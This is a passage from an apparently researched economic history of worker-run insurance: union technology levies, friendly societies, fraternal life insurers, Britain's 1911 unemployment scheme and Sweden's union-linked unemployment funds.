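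The committee had a disappointing record in retraining people and finding them jobs. Money was one problem, since $500,000 would have provided only $500 each for 1,000 workers, even with nothing spent on research or administration. Retraining also could not create vacancies at other employers in a town, and displaced telephone operators had done best where shops and offices were hiring.

### Why a levy takes bargaining power

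The four funds differed most in what the union could withhold, and in who was left out.

| Fund | What the union could withhold | Who got little or nothing | What threatened the money | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | Nearly all new recordings | Musicians who needed steady work | Falling record sales | The union, then an independent trustee |
| Miners | Coal | From 1960, miners out of work for over a year | Falling output and a fixed royalty | Three trustees, dominated by the union |
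| Longshoremen | Consent to new working methods | Casual, "B" and future workers | Stoppages, and the end of the contract | Union and employers jointly |
| Armour | Little, once the company had decided to close a plant | Most workers who needed a new job | A low limit on total payments | Company, union and neutral members |

A union could win a substantial levy only while employers still needed its members. Records replaced live musicians, but musicians were needed to make them. Mining machines still needed miners to run them, and in 1960 employers could not unload a ship without longshoremen. Early twentieth-century bottle blowers had no such power once unskilled workers could run the automatic machine.

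People who had already lost their jobs had no labor to withhold, so they depended on former colleagues to bargain for them. Those colleagues had their own interests to protect. The recording musicians took back half of the record levy, and the longshoremen reserved their fund for men who were already registered.

### Did the levies slow technology or raise prices?

The levy on records seems to have done little harm. Leiter notes that record prices did not rise after the 1944 settlement. Prices might have fallen without the levy, so buyers may have borne some of the cost. Sales of records subject to the levy still grew from $150.6 million in 1949 to $178 million in 1954, according to Variety.

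The levy was poorly aimed, though. Radio stations bought only about 1% of all records, so they contributed almost nothing, even though they were the businesses using records in place of live bands. Most of the money came from records played at home, which the union had never objected to. A charge each time a station played a record would have been fairer but harder to collect, and the union had more power over record companies than over radio stations.

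A heavier charge on television drove work abroad. From 1951 the union demanded 5% from producers who hired its members to record music for filmed programmes. Leiter describes this as 5% of the income from leasing the film, while the musicians Burlingame interviewed remembered it as 5% of the whole budget. Producers could avoid the charge by not hiring American musicians, and most bought recorded music from overseas instead. By 1955 four-fifths of filmed television programmes used it.

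The Guild dropped the charge in 1958 in return for a minimum number of recording sessions, and Burlingame reports that the foreign soundtracks had virtually disappeared within two years. The guaranteed sessions and the success of a few programmes with original scores probably helped too. But the charge was badly designed, because it penalised producers for employing the people it was meant to protect.

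The coal royalty gave operators no reason to avoid machines, since they paid the same amount on a ton cut by machine as on a ton cut by hand. It may have driven away some of the mines' customers by making coal more expensive than oil or gas, but it is unclear how many.

On the docks, the payments sped up mechanisation because employers got rules that had held it back removed in return. The employers owed the same $5 million a year however many machines they installed, so they had an incentive to install more. Other unions at the time also wanted to share the gains more than they wanted to stop the machines. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, quotes the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, as insisting about 75 years ago that it had never "sought to halt technical developments".

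The musicians halted recording to win their levy, and the halt probably hurt the public more than the levy did. The largest companies made almost no new commercial recordings with instruments for more than two years. In a 1942 Gallup poll, 73% of Americans wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo. After further disputes, including one over keeping school orchestras off the radio, Congress passed the Lea Act of 1946 to limit the union's power over broadcasters. Radio stations then employed fewer staff musicians.

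## Why did the societies give way to the state?

Governments had begun to take over the work of mutual aid societies long before American musicians and miners won their levies. Britain started paying state pensions to the elderly poor in January 1909, and an Act of 1911 created compulsory insurance against sickness and, in a few trades, unemployment. In the United States, fraternal orders lost most of their life insurance business between 1900 and 1930. Over roughly the same years, states introduced pensions for mothers and made employers compensate injured workers.

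Historians disagree about why the societies declined. Some think the societies were going bankrupt, some blame regulation, and others argue that public programmes left people with little reason to join. Nearly all of this debate concerns sickness and life insurance. Trade union unemployment funds were still expanding at the time of the 1911 Act, so they need a separate explanation.

### Were friendly societies going bankrupt?

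In a 1965 article, the historian Bentley Gilbert argued that friendly societies gave way to the state because of insolvency. Broten (2010), in *From Sickness to Death*, summarises the argument before testing it. In Gilbert's account, as people lived longer, the societies paid sick benefit year after year to old men who would never work again. These payments were really pensions, and members' contributions had never been high enough to fund them. Fewer young men joined, which made the problem worse.

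Gilbert argued that this strain changed the societies' politics. In 1891 the head of the Manchester Unity of Oddfellows declared, "We resent state interference in our affairs". Less than fifteen years later, a representative of the order promised "cordial support" for a state pension, provided it was separate from the Poor Law and gave the government no power over the order's management. A pension paid from taxes would relieve the societies of some of their most expensive members without competing for workers' weekly contributions. Gilbert thought the Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 could not have passed unless the societies had acquiesced.

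Victorian actuaries certainly believed that the societies were in trouble. To value a society, an actuary estimated everything its existing members would claim in future, then compared this with the money it held and the contributions they had still to pay. Downing (2015), in *The Friendly Planet*, reports the results for several affiliated orders between 1881 and 1886:

| Order | Members | Shortfall | Shortfall per member |
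|---|---|---|---|
| Foresters | 540,167 | £2,312,728 | £4.28 |
| Shepherds, Ashton Unity | 53,446 | £315,628 | £5.91 |
| Grand United Order of Oddfellows | 33,729 | £181,212 | £5.37 |
| Sons of Temperance | 12,214 | £54,407 | £4.45 |

The Foresters' shortfall equaled about five years of sick pay at the rates Broten found in a sample of their branches. Some branches were much worse off. One in Yorkshire, founded in 1834, was short by £29 a member and had less than a quarter of the assets it needed.

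Like many older societies, the Yorkshire branch charged every member the same, whatever his age when he joined. A man who joined at forty would pay for fewer years than one who joined at twenty, and he would claim more per year because sickness rose steeply after forty. Recruiting him made the society larger but could increase its shortfall. Competition made this hard to correct, because a society that raised its contributions struggled to attract new members.

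A shortfall in an actuarial valuation did not mean that a society was about to stop paying benefits. In *A Young Man's Benefit*, a study of the North American Odd Fellows, Herbert and George Emery raised five objections to these valuations. Actuaries had to guess interest rates decades ahead. They ignored future recruits, whose contributions would help pay older members' claims, and members who would leave and forfeit their benefits. They assumed that a society would never raise its dues, and they did not estimate its chance of running out of money in any particular year.

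Their predictions were also poor. In 1845 the actuary Francis Neison calculated that the Oddfellows would be nearly £10 million short by 1865, which proved far too pessimistic. Ismay adds that valuations ignored the donations from other branches that kept some struggling branches open.

In British Columbia, the Emerys found that Odd Fellows lodges charging flat contributions were very unlikely to fail. They describe a "young man's" society, whose typical member was seldom ill and had no savings or family to fall back on. If such men left once they had savings, they would never become expensive to the lodge. But the British Columbia lodges were a small sample, and Downing notes that the American Odd Fellows eventually dismantled their sickness scheme because it was unfit for purpose.

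### What the Foresters' accounts show

Broten used the Emerys' methods on the Foresters, whose branches were called courts. There were about 3,000 courts at the end of the nineteenth century, and he found usable balance sheets for eight. For each year, he estimated how much sick pay a court should have expected to pay, based on its size, its age and whether it was in a village, a town or a city. He then calculated its margin, which he calls the risk loading:

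π = P / E − 1

Here P is the contributions received per member and E is the expected sick pay per member. A court with π = 0.25 collected 25% more than it expected to pay out.

Seven of the eight courts collected enough in contributions to cover expected sick pay. In the years Broten picks out, before or close to the 1908 Act, five usually had a margin of 14% to 33%, and two had much more. The exception was Anchor of Hope in Ipswich, where contributions fell 6% short in 1903 and 14% short in 1907, but interest and other income made up the difference. Broten puts the chance that its claims would exceed its whole income at no more than about one in 8,000 in any of those years.

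That last figure is probably too optimistic. Broten's statistical model treats each pound of sick pay as a separate event, so a court that expected to pay £400 would rarely be off by more than £40. But one long illness could cost many pounds, so real claims must have varied more. The margins are better evidence. They show that most of these courts could pay their current claims comfortably, but not that the same contributions would be enough once the members were older. Broten left the members' ages out of his calculation, although some of the balance sheets recorded them. Courts whose papers survived may also have been better run than average.

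Members' ages mattered because these courts paid older members' claims partly from young members' contributions. This can continue as long as enough young people keep joining. Broten's figures for the whole order show that the number of new Foresters began to fall around 1890, while total membership was still rising. Downing finds that members tended to recruit people of about their own age, so an ageing branch attracted older recruits.

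Downing therefore thinks the actuaries' worries were justified. He finds that Foresters courts that still charged flat contributions did significantly worse in the valuations of 1881 to 1886 than most of the courts that charged older entrants more. Courts that gave up flat contributions attracted more members and grew richer between 1879 and 1907, and reform also made branches less likely to close. Gorsky, who studied friendly societies in nineteenth-century Bristol, similarly concludes that trust and close personal ties were not enough to protect the societies from actuarial risk.

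Flat contributions were thus a serious weakness, but the largest orders were already correcting it. Gilbert's account holds for some badly priced branches but not for the movement as a whole. It is also uncertain how much financial worry changed the societies' politics. As late as 1898, only nine of the 34 friendly society representatives who gave evidence to an official inquiry on pensions gave even weak support to a state scheme.

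### How American lodges priced life insurance

American fraternal orders also charged flat rates, but for life insurance, and in their early years most kept no reserves. They used a method called assessment. When a member died, the order collected a fixed sum from each surviving member and gave the money to the family. Members paid nothing in advance, which the orders advertised with the slogan "Keep your reserve in your pocket!"

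To see why this was fragile, imagine an order with 1,000 members that pays $1,000 for each death and assesses everyone one dollar. Each year, eight in every thousand younger members die and thirty in every thousand older ones:

| Younger members | Older members | Expected deaths a year | Yearly cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10.2 | $10.20 |
| 500 | 500 | 19 | $19.00 |
| 100 | 900 | 27.8 | $27.80 |

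Covering a younger member's own risk costs $8 a year. When only 100 members are older, he overpays by $2.20, which he may not mind if he enjoys the lodge. When half the members are older, he overpays by $11, and a new order of young men could offer him the same cover for $8. If he and his friends leave, older members who have paid for other people's funerals for decades may not be able to afford cover for their own.

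This problem took a generation to appear, and until then assessment insurance was very cheap. *The Rise and Fall of the Fraternal Life Insurer* (Zanjani, 2003) estimates that the fraternal orders' share of the American life insurance market grew from almost nothing in 1870 to more than half in the 1890s. By then many orders could see failure coming and began to charge older members more. Some also built up reserves.

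### Did regulation destroy the fraternal insurers?

Zanjani attributes much of the orders' rise and fall to the law. In the late nineteenth century, American states required ordinary life insurers to hold reserves, file accounts and submit to inspection, but exempted fraternal orders. The orders declined as the states ended this exemption, and by 1930 they had only 8% of the market.

The established orders helped write the new rules. In 1900 their association, the National Fraternal Congress, proposed a law that would make new orders hold reserves and charge at least a minimum rate, but would exempt existing orders. The older orders had an interest in this because new orders with young members could undercut them. Model laws of 1910 and 1912 required regular valuations of every order, though they gave existing orders several years to improve. The number of states with a law on minimum rates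 or valuations rose from 13 in 1910 to 39 in 1920, when those states had nearly 80% of the American population.

States adopted minimum-rate laws at different times, so Zanjani could compare states with and without them. He counted the fraternal insurers founded in each state each year from 1899 to 1920, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The number of new fraternal insurers fell by about 45% once a state had adopted minimum rates. Workers' compensation laws had no such effect. Group insurance, which employers bought for their staff, made up only 3% of life insurance in 1920, too small a share to explain much.

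This is good evidence that the laws discouraged people from starting new orders. It is weaker evidence about the decline of existing orders, because few states had kept the records needed to measure the orders' market share. The number of new orders was also falling nationwide for other reasons, and this decline was larger than the effect of the laws. Zanjani suspects that the laws contributed to the nationwide decline too, since an order founded in an unregulated state could not easily expand into a regulated one, but he cannot say by how much. The orders had also begun to lose market share before 1910, when most states had not yet passed the laws.

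Charging adequate prices could reduce the amount of insurance an order's members held. In 1919 Woodmen of the World, a large order, adopted the rates in the National Fraternal Congress's table, and its members' insurance fell by about $350 million, or about 4% of all fraternal life insurance in the country.

Zanjani concludes that the rules were a burden on the industry. Downing agrees that the orders could not compete once the law ended pay-as-you-go insurance, but he blames that pricing method, which had let them promise more than their charges covered. The two accounts are compatible, because the laws removed the orders' price advantage, and much of that advantage had come from leaving future costs for later members to pay. Zanjani also notes that fraternal life insurance was unimportant until after the states began to regulate ordinary insurers.

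Regulation could have gone differently, as it did in Britain. There, a government official, the Registrar of Friendly Societies, supported the societies and encouraged them to reform their pricing over several decades. American orders failed to agree on reform among themselves, and then had to change their pricing quickly under laws that many of them opposed.

Whatever the laws' exact effect, Americans who gave up on the lodges mostly turned to private companies for life insurance, rather than to the state. Between 1910 and 1920 the value of fraternal life insurance fell by 9%, while the value of life insurance from ordinary companies rose by 158%.

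### Did public programmes remove the reason to join?

Beito thinks governments did replace much of what the lodges offered. He calls mutual aid "a creature of necessity" and argues that fraternal societies lost their main purpose when public programmes removed the need. No American state had mothers' pensions or workers' compensation in 1910, and almost all had both by 1931. Lodge leaders recognised the threat. In 1915 the magazine of the Fraternal Order of Eagles warned that government provision was making the order's benefits less attractive, and that no order could survive on recreation alone.

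His best evidence comes from orphanages and homes for the elderly. In the 1930s the Security Benefit Association, an order based in Kansas, closed its orphanage and explained that public money was now available for dependent children. It gave the same reason when it closed its home for the elderly several years later. The Loyal Order of Moose kept its orphanage open, but applications fell sharply in the decades after the Depression.

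The case that the state displaced the societies is weaker for insurance. Fraternal life insurance had shrunk to 8% of the market by 1930, five years before the Social Security Act. Beito accepts that the exact effect of the welfare state is hard to trace and names other causes, including commercial insurers, radio and films. Doctors also did the societies a lot of damage. From the 1910s, medical associations penalised doctors who worked for lodges under contract and pressed hospitals to turn away lodge patients.

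British friendly societies offer a better test, because the state entered their main line of business in a single step. Downing examined a sample of Foresters courts between 1908 and 1923, and found that they sold extra voluntary cover to people who had come to them for state insurance. The courts' finances improved, and he calls the period an "Indian summer". If state insurance had made the societies redundant, people should have dropped their voluntary cover soon after 1911.

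National figures also show no sign of a collapse. Harris reports that the organisations in the societies' national conference had 5.8 million voluntary members in 1910 and 7,336,189 in 1938, when they had another 5,941,466 members for state insurance. The conference had grown from 47 organisations to 92, so the figures do not prove that the movement itself had grown. Some societies certainly closed. In 1947 a witness told Mass-Observation, a social research organisation, that many had disappeared after the 1911 Act.

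Harris concludes that the rise of state welfare was more a response to the societies' difficulties than a cause of them. Working-class culture was changing, and commercial insurers were already taking business from the societies before the state intervened. Downing also finds that attendance at English Oddfellows' lodge meetings was persistently low from the mid-nineteenth century, long before any public programme could have kept people away. State insurance also reached many people whom the societies had never covered, especially women and the unskilled.

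Many members had mixed feelings about the change. In a 1910 debate in the Foresters' magazine over whether state insurance was desirable, at least two contributors said yes, while another called the plan a tax on thrift.

### What the Act of 1911 did

The National Insurance Act of 1911 had separate parts for health and unemployment. In both, the worker and the employer paid flat weekly contributions and the state added a subsidy. The health part covered about 13 million workers, who received their benefits through approved societies. These were friendly societies, trade unions and commercial insurers that the government had licensed to run the scheme.

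The unemployment part was the world's first compulsory national scheme of its kind, and was much smaller. Whiteside (2015), in *Who were the Unemployed?*, puts its coverage at 2.5 million workers in a few trades, including building, shipbuilding and engineering. Skilled men in these trades already had out-of-work benefit from their unions, and the government had recruited union leaders to help design the scheme. The Act extended cover to the unskilled men who worked beside them. Skilled workers, who were less often unemployed, subsidised the rest through their contributions. The voluntary funds that Swiss and German towns tried in the 1890s had failed largely because people in steady jobs would not subsidise the others.

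A worker earned one week of benefit for every five weeks of contributions, and could draw at most fifteen weeks a year. This limit was close to the fourteen weeks that the Engineers had paid at their full rate. Earning all fifteen weeks took 75 weeks of contributions, so a man who worked only now and then could never build up much. Winston Churchill spoke of the "morality of mathematics". Officials would use the contribution record to distinguish deserving from undeserving claimants, and would not have to judge anyone's character.

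Unlike the unions' own benefit, the state scheme did not help workers defend the standard rate. It paid nothing to people who quit, were dismissed for misconduct or were involved in a strike or lockout, even if they were defending an established agreement.

A union with its own out-of-work benefit could still take part by paying the state benefit alongside it and reclaiming the money after an audit. One shipbuilding employer feared that unions would use employers' contributions to support strikers, and told officials, "you will use my money to help him". To prevent this, auditors made unions separate ordinary unemployment from disputes in their accounts. Unions accepted the extra work because it kept their officials involved in filling skilled jobs. Otherwise, their members would have had to claim at the government's new labour exchanges, which might send less qualified men to the same vacancies.

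### Workers who tried to stay out

Many workers resisted when the government tried to extend the scheme. In 1916 it added people doing war work, who were likely to lose their jobs when peace came. By 1917 only 188,600 of about 4.5 million had registered. Unions argued that they could give their members better support for less money, but few members needed support at the time because the war had created jobs for everyone.

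The cotton industry had its own wartime scheme. A board of employers and workers shared out the available work and put a levy on spindles and looms to top up the wages of underemployed workers through their union branches. The scheme came about a quarter of a century before the musicians' fund, but lasted only as long as the war.

In 1920 Parliament extended unemployment insurance to all manual workers except those in farming and domestic service. An industry could opt out if it offered benefits at least as good, but the Treasury refused to approve schemes limited to union members. It feared these schemes would take the skilled workers and leave the state with those at high risk of unemployment, a form of adverse selection on the scale of whole industries. Banking and insurance were the only industries to opt out before the government suspended this right in 1921.

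### The state fund in the slump

The extended scheme had barely started when unemployment soared in the winter of 1920–21. In June 1921 the labour exchanges had three million claims, a million of them from workers on short time. Many claimants had paid too little to qualify, and others soon used up their fifteen weeks. Some were former soldiers, and no government wanted to send them to the Poor Law. Ministers therefore paid benefit in advance of contributions, assuming that people would pay in once trade recovered. In 1922 they added allowances for dependants.

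Trade did not recover enough, so the fund fell into deficit and stayed there until the government overhauled the system between 1931 and 1934. The careful ratio between contributions and benefits had disappeared long before then.

Without that ratio, officials had to decide who deserved support, and they knew much less about local jobs than a craft union, which could simply check its vacancy book. From 1922 a long-term claimant had to show that he was "genuinely seeking work". A tribunal would ask how many firms he had visited, how far he had travelled and whether he had spoken to a manager or only to a workmate. He could lose his benefit for six months if his answers were poor, even in a town with no vacancies. In 1926 the official who heard final appeals ruled that the most important fact was "the state of the claimant's mind".

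Women did especially badly. Labour exchanges had to offer them jobs as domestic servants, and a woman who refused lost her benefit. If she accepted, she left the insurance scheme, because it did not cover domestic service. A Labour government abolished the job-search test in 1930. From 1931, people who had exhausted their insurance faced a means test that counted the income of their whole household.

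The scheme could also help employers cut wages. In 1925 the miners' union complained to the prime minister that collieries were taking a few pence off the basic rate without putting anything in writing. Tribunals relied on written evidence, so men who refused the lower rate could not prove that the employer had broken an agreement, and they lost their benefit. The Engineers had once paid men ten shillings a week, which helped them refuse this kind of cut.

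In trades with good industrial relations, unions and employers used the scheme to support work-sharing. Textile dyers and finishers in Bradford arranged short time so that workers could combine reduced wages with state benefit. Whiteside notes that such an arrangement could keep 60% more labour attached to a trade than the trade needed. Ten years after the 1911 Act, its successor was subsidising the irregular employment that the Act had been meant to reduce.

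Meanwhile, the unions withdrew from running the scheme. The 183 workers' associations that were paying state benefit in 1921 had more than four million members. By 1926 three-quarters of them had stopped, because the law required them to pay a benefit of their own as well and they could no longer afford it. Strikes and high unemployment had emptied their funds.

### Why the approved societies ended in 1948

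Approved societies all collected the same contributions for state health insurance, but each kept its own surplus and could spend it on extra benefits. If two societies each collected £1,000, and one paid £800 in claims while the other paid £1,000, the first had £200 for additional treatment and the second had nothing. Societies therefore competed for healthy members, and the people who needed cover least got the best cover.

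Mass unemployment widened the gap. Labour exchanges sent older and less healthy claimants to apply for sickness benefit instead, so societies in depressed areas paid for unemployment as well as illness. In 1936 the Government Actuary blamed harsh unemployment rules for a considerable part of the societies' spending on disablement.

Commercial insurers such as the Prudential prospered under the system. Whiteside writes that friendly societies went into steep decline, which is hard to reconcile with the millions of voluntary members in Harris's figures for 1938. Their decline may have been more in influence and market share than in membership. The contrast between societies persuaded many on the political left that insurance was the wrong basis for health care. William Beveridge, who had helped to design the unemployment scheme of 1911, proposed a universal system in his 1942 report. In 1948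 the Labour government opened the National Health Service and ran national insurance directly, which ended the approved societies' role. Friendly societies could still sell voluntary cover, but they had lost the millions of state members who had been potential customers for it.

### What a government could do that a society could not

Governments found it harder than unions to check unemployment insurance claims, and their own fund was soon in deficit. But a government could raise taxes, borrow and make people join.

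Compulsory insurance kept low-risk workers in the pool. It also removed the competition that had held friendly societies' contributions too low, since nobody could leave for a cheaper rival. Taxation brought in money from people outside the insured trades, many of whom still had incomes in a slump. When the war ended, the government paid former soldiers and munitions workers a temporary tax-funded benefit that required no contributions and was substantially higher than the insurance benefit.

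Borrowing mattered most when a slump came before a fund had built up a reserve. Suppose a fund insured 1,000 workers for ten shillings a week, and 20% were unemployed for two years and then 5% for eight. If the fund had to balance its books every week, it would charge each person in work two shillings and sixpence a week during the slump and about sixpence afterwards. If it could borrow without interest, it could charge about tenpence-halfpenny throughout. It would owe nearly £6,800 after two years and clear the debt by the end of the tenth. A union could charge this steady rate only if it had already saved the money or found a lender.

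The debt shrinks only if unemployment falls far enough. If unemployment settled at 10% instead of 5%, the fund would pay out 1,000 shillings a week, take in less than 800 and never clear its debt. Interwar Britain was in a similar position. The government could keep paying because it could draw on taxes, and it could also change the terms whenever it chose. Unions had always been able to change their terms too, but a member who objected could at least go to his branch meeting and argue with the people who had made the decision.

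### Why the answer differs between societies

Poor pricing best explains why individual friendly society branches and many American assessment orders failed. Both charged too little while their members were young. Poor pricing does not explain why the state took over in Britain, where the largest orders had spent decades improving their finances. In American life insurance, the new laws made it much harder for societies that had charged too little to survive, and private companies gained most of the business.

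Public programmes clearly replaced some mutual aid. The American orphanages lost their purpose when governments began to support children directly, and in 1948 British friendly societies lost a role that the state had given them. Between 1911 and 1948, however, the state was also the British societies' best source of new customers.

None of this explains what happened to the union unemployment funds, which were in reasonable shape before 1911. The government copied many of their rules, paid benefits through their branches and insured the men they had left out, but it was not stepping in to rescue them. The slump after 1920 ended most of these arrangements. State benefit probably also made it easier for unions to give up their own schemes, because an unemployed member no longer depended on his branch for an income. Several other European countries left the funds in union hands and subsidised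 them.

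## Where do worker-run unemployment funds survive?

Large unemployment funds that grew out of unions survive in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, where public money pays for most of the benefits. They are part of the Ghent system, named after the Belgian city that introduced it in 1901, in which union-linked funds run unemployment insurance with state subsidies. A recent American proposal for workers displaced by AI uses this system as a model.

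### How the subsidy began and spread

Unions in Ghent already paid their own out-of-work benefit, and the city added a percentage to it. If a union paid a member two francs a day and the city added 50 percent, he received three. The unions still decided who qualified, and they had to spend their own money on every claim, which gave them a reason to check it. Workers outside the unions could get a similar supplement if they drew on their savings while unemployed, but few did.

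Other towns copied Ghent, and national governments followed. Norway began subsidising union funds in 1906, Denmark in 1907 and Finland in 1917. Czechoslovakia adopted the system in 1925, though its communist unions opposed it. Swedish unions had run help funds since the 1870s, but the state did not support them until the 1930s.

Most of the countries that tried the system later gave it up. Norway changed to compulsory public insurance in 1938, and the Netherlands did the same after the Second World War. Belgium made insurance compulsory in 1944 but let the unions keep paying the benefit, so unemployed Belgians can still collect it from a union or a public office. Lists of Ghent countries usually also include Iceland, although employers there finance the insurance through a payroll charge.

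### What a Swedish graduate gets

Akademikernas a-kassa, the largest Swedish unemployment fund (*a-kassa*) for graduates, had 819,569 members in June 2026. According to its *About the membership*, anyone who lives and has worked in Sweden (a summer job counts) can join if they have a degree, are studying for one or do a job that normally requires one. Members do not have to belong to a union. They can also keep their cover if they change occupation, for example from teacher to train driver, whereas nineteenth-century craftsmen usually lost theirs when they left their trade.

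A law that took effect in October 2025 set the main terms. Akademikernas a-kassa's *Arbetslöshetsrapporten 2026* (2026) describes most of them, and *Compensation from the unemployment insurance fund (a-kassa)*, a guide by Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish public employment service, gives the ceiling. Amounts are in Swedish kronor (SEK).

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fee | SEK 140 a month, about €13 |
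| Earnings needed in the previous 12 months | At least SEK 11,000 in each of four months, and SEK 120,000 in total |
| Benefit after a full year's membership | 80% of earnings for 100 days, 70% for the next 100, then 65% |
| Ceiling | SEK 27,200 a month before tax |
| Duration | 100 days for someone with 4–7 months of sufficient earnings, 200 days for 8–10 months, 300 days for 11 or more |

The fund counts working days, so 300 days last about fourteen months. People who have belonged for six to eleven months start at 60% of earnings instead of 80%, and newer members start at 50%. Someone who joins only when she hears that her employer plans redundancies therefore gets much less. This rule is a milder version of the Cigar Makers' two-year wait. Claimants must also register with the employment service, report their job search every month and be ready to accept suitable work.

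For well-paid staff, the ceiling matters more than the percentages. The maximum benefit is 80% of SEK 34,000 a month, so a programmer who earned SEK 60,000 gets only 45% of her salary. The later rates, applied to the same capped earnings, would give her SEK 23,800 and then SEK 22,100. The last amount is 37% of her salary, not far above the share that the Engineers' benefit replaced. Her shortfall is unusually large, but the fund reports that 73% of claimants hit the ceiling in 2025.

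Many unions sell income insurance to fill this gap, usually as part of their dues. To be covered, a union member must also belong to a fund. A typical policy raises the fund's benefit to 80% of the member's actual salary for a limited number of months, which would give the programmer another SEK 20,800 a month. The state does not subsidise this insurance, so its cost depends on how many of the union's own members are out of work. *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* (Kjellberg, 2011) reports that when unemployment rose sharply in 2009, the metalworkers' union, IF Metall, had no income insurance, and by then it would have been very expensive to provide. The building workers' union had income insurance but later had to abolish it.

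### Who pays when members lose their jobs

Sweden's 24 funds paid out SEK 24.4 billion in 2025, and members' fees covered 21% of it. Most of the rest came from a charge on earnings that employers and the self-employed pay to the state. The funds could not have paid this alone. Their combined capital at the end of the year was SEK 2.2 billion, enough for about a month of benefits, according to IAF's *Arbetslöshetskassornas ekonomi 2025* (2026), an annual review by the government inspectorate that supervises them.

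The funds can manage with so little because each one's payment to the state depends on its membership and its average daily benefit, not on how many members are claiming. If unemployment among graduates doubled, Akademikernas a-kassa would have more claims to process, but the state would pay nearly all of the extra benefit. The Swedish system has thus moved almost all of the correlated risk that ruined so many union funds to the government.

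The subsidy also gives people in secure jobs a reason to stay. Akademikernas a-kassa paid out SEK 2.9 billion in 2025, or about SEK 300 a month per member, while the monthly fee was SEK 140. Membership gains them less than the difference between those two amounts, because workers who never join can still claim a lower benefit, but graduates as a group still get a good return.

Graduates still subsidise other workers to some extent. Their fund's fees bring in about SEK 1.3 billion a year, and IAF reports that the fund's payment to the state makes up 82% of its costs. On those figures, graduates cover nearly two-fifths of their own benefits, compared with a fifth for all funds together. The transport workers' fund charges the same SEK 140, although 7.7% of its members were unemployed in December 2025, compared with 2.2% of the graduates. The building workers' fund had the highest fee in the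 country, at SEK 188. IAF attributes most of the differences in fees between funds to administration costs.

In exchange for this security, the funds have little independence. Parliament decides the level and length of benefit, and IAF checks the funds' accounts and membership figures. The Engineers paid members to hold out for a standard rate, but these funds can do so only if the law allows members to refuse the job.

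### When Sweden made members pay more

In 2006, members' fees covered less than a tenth of benefits. The centre-right government that took office that autumn wanted them to cover much more. From January 2007 it charged the funds up to SEK 300 a month for each member in work, depending on the fund's unemployment rate, and abolished the tax relief on union dues and fund fees. Most union funds raised their monthly fees from around SEK 90–105 to SEK 330–365. With the tax relief gone, some members paid six times as much as before.

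Union funds lost 345,200 members in 2007, a tenth of the total, and another 53,800 in 2008. Membership in all funds, including those outside the unions, fell from 3.8 million to 3.3 million in two years, according to The Local's *Job loss insurance plans shed 500,000 members* (2008).

Most of these people left before the fees differed much between occupations. The closer link came in July 2008, when the government began to charge each fund a third of the benefits it paid to its own unemployed members. At first this made membership cheaper, because unemployment was low. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reported that about 90% of members paid less, typically around SEK 250. Then the financial crisis reached Swedish industry, and the fees moved apart. Kjellberg's figures show how far:

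| Fund | December 2006 | January 2007 | July 2009 | December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | SEK 90 | SEK 240 | SEK 90 | SEK 90 |
| Journalists | 105 | 347 | 205 | 190 |
| Metalworkers | 93 | 339 | 384 | 390 |
| Hotel and restaurant workers | 97 | 361 | 430 | 405 |
| Theatre employees | 99 | 375 | 405 | 412 |
| Musicians | 115 | 415 | 415 | 444 |

In May 2009 the metalworkers' fee rose from SEK 209 to SEK 384. By December, 10.5% of the fund's members were unemployed, compared with 2% of graduates. Metalworkers who still had jobs were paying four times as much as graduate engineers, who generally earned more and were less likely to need the benefits. Some non-manual workers, such as theatre employees and musicians, also paid high fees.

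When the price of membership rose, low earners accounted for 60% of the members lost in 2007 and 2008. Membership also fell steeply among people under 25, many of whom never joined. The hotel and restaurant workers' fund lost more than a third of its members in those two years, despite high unemployment in the industry. Many of these people needed the insurance but could not afford it, which fits what Landais and colleagues found about those who dropped out in 2007. Some of the safest workers also left, including public employees who thought their jobs were secure and people close to retirement.

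The reform is an imperfect natural experiment because the economy was booming in 2007, which made insurance seem less necessary, and the end of tax relief made union membership more expensive at the same time. But funds that raised their fees more did lose more members. The graduate fund raised its fee by SEK 150 and lost 5% of its members in 2007, while the funds of the main blue-collar confederation mostly raised theirs by about SEK 240 to 260 and lost 11%. Between 2007 and 2010, the blue-collar funds lost 15% of their members, while the graduate fund grew by 5%.

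The government had hoped above all to restrain wages, expecting a union to hesitate before demanding a pay rise that would cost its members jobs and so raise the fund's fee. But the 2007 pay round brought larger increases than any since 1997, and unions with many low-paid members won above-average increases again in 2010 despite their high fees. Kjellberg explains that funds, unions and pay agreements did not cover the same groups. The graduate fund served members of many unions, and unions coordinated their pay claims across industries, so one union's restraint might do little to lower its own fund's fee. A union of low-paid workers that accepted a smaller rise might also have lost even more members.

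The government cut fees by SEK 50 a month in July 2009 because it worried that people were going into the crisis without insurance. In January 2014 fees returned to roughly their pre-2007 level. Membership has recovered only partly. Funds covered 83% of the labour force at the end of 2006, 70% at the end of 2008 and 72% in 2025, although the statistics now include a slightly wider age range.

Equal fees make steady industries pay for those that lay people off every winter, and give employers in the seasonal industries less reason to change. That is a reasonable argument for charging each occupation for its own risk, but an occupation's fee then rises fastest when its members are losing work, as union levies did in a slump. The Swedish fee rose this way even though the state paid two-thirds of the benefit. A fund for translators or illustrators that had to pay the whole cost itself would have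 a much worse problem.

### Why the funds bring unions members

When Kjellberg wrote, about 70% of employees in Sweden, Denmark and Finland belonged to unions, a high rate that he attributes partly to their union-run unemployment funds. In Norway, which is similar in many other ways but gave up the system, the rate was 50 to 55%. The countries also differ in their unions' history and in how employers bargain, so the funds may not account for the whole gap.

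The events of 2007 are better evidence. Swedish unions lost 245,000 members in two years, and the proportion of employees in a union fell from 77% to 71%, after previously declining by less than a percentage point a year. Most workers could legally have left the fund and stayed in the union, but many thought of the two fees as one bill and stopped paying both. Union membership had risen in the deep recession of the early 1990s, when people wanted protection, but it did not rise in 2009, and it fell among the blue-collar workers with the highest fees.

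The link between fund and union membership in Sweden has been weakening for decades. About 3% of members in Swedish union funds had not joined the union around 1990, and almost 19% had not by 2010. In the graduate fund the figure is now 38%, according to Akademikernas a-kassa's *Månadsrapport juni 2026* (2026). Income insurance gives well-paid workers a separate reason to join the union, but it offers little to those who earn less than the ceiling.

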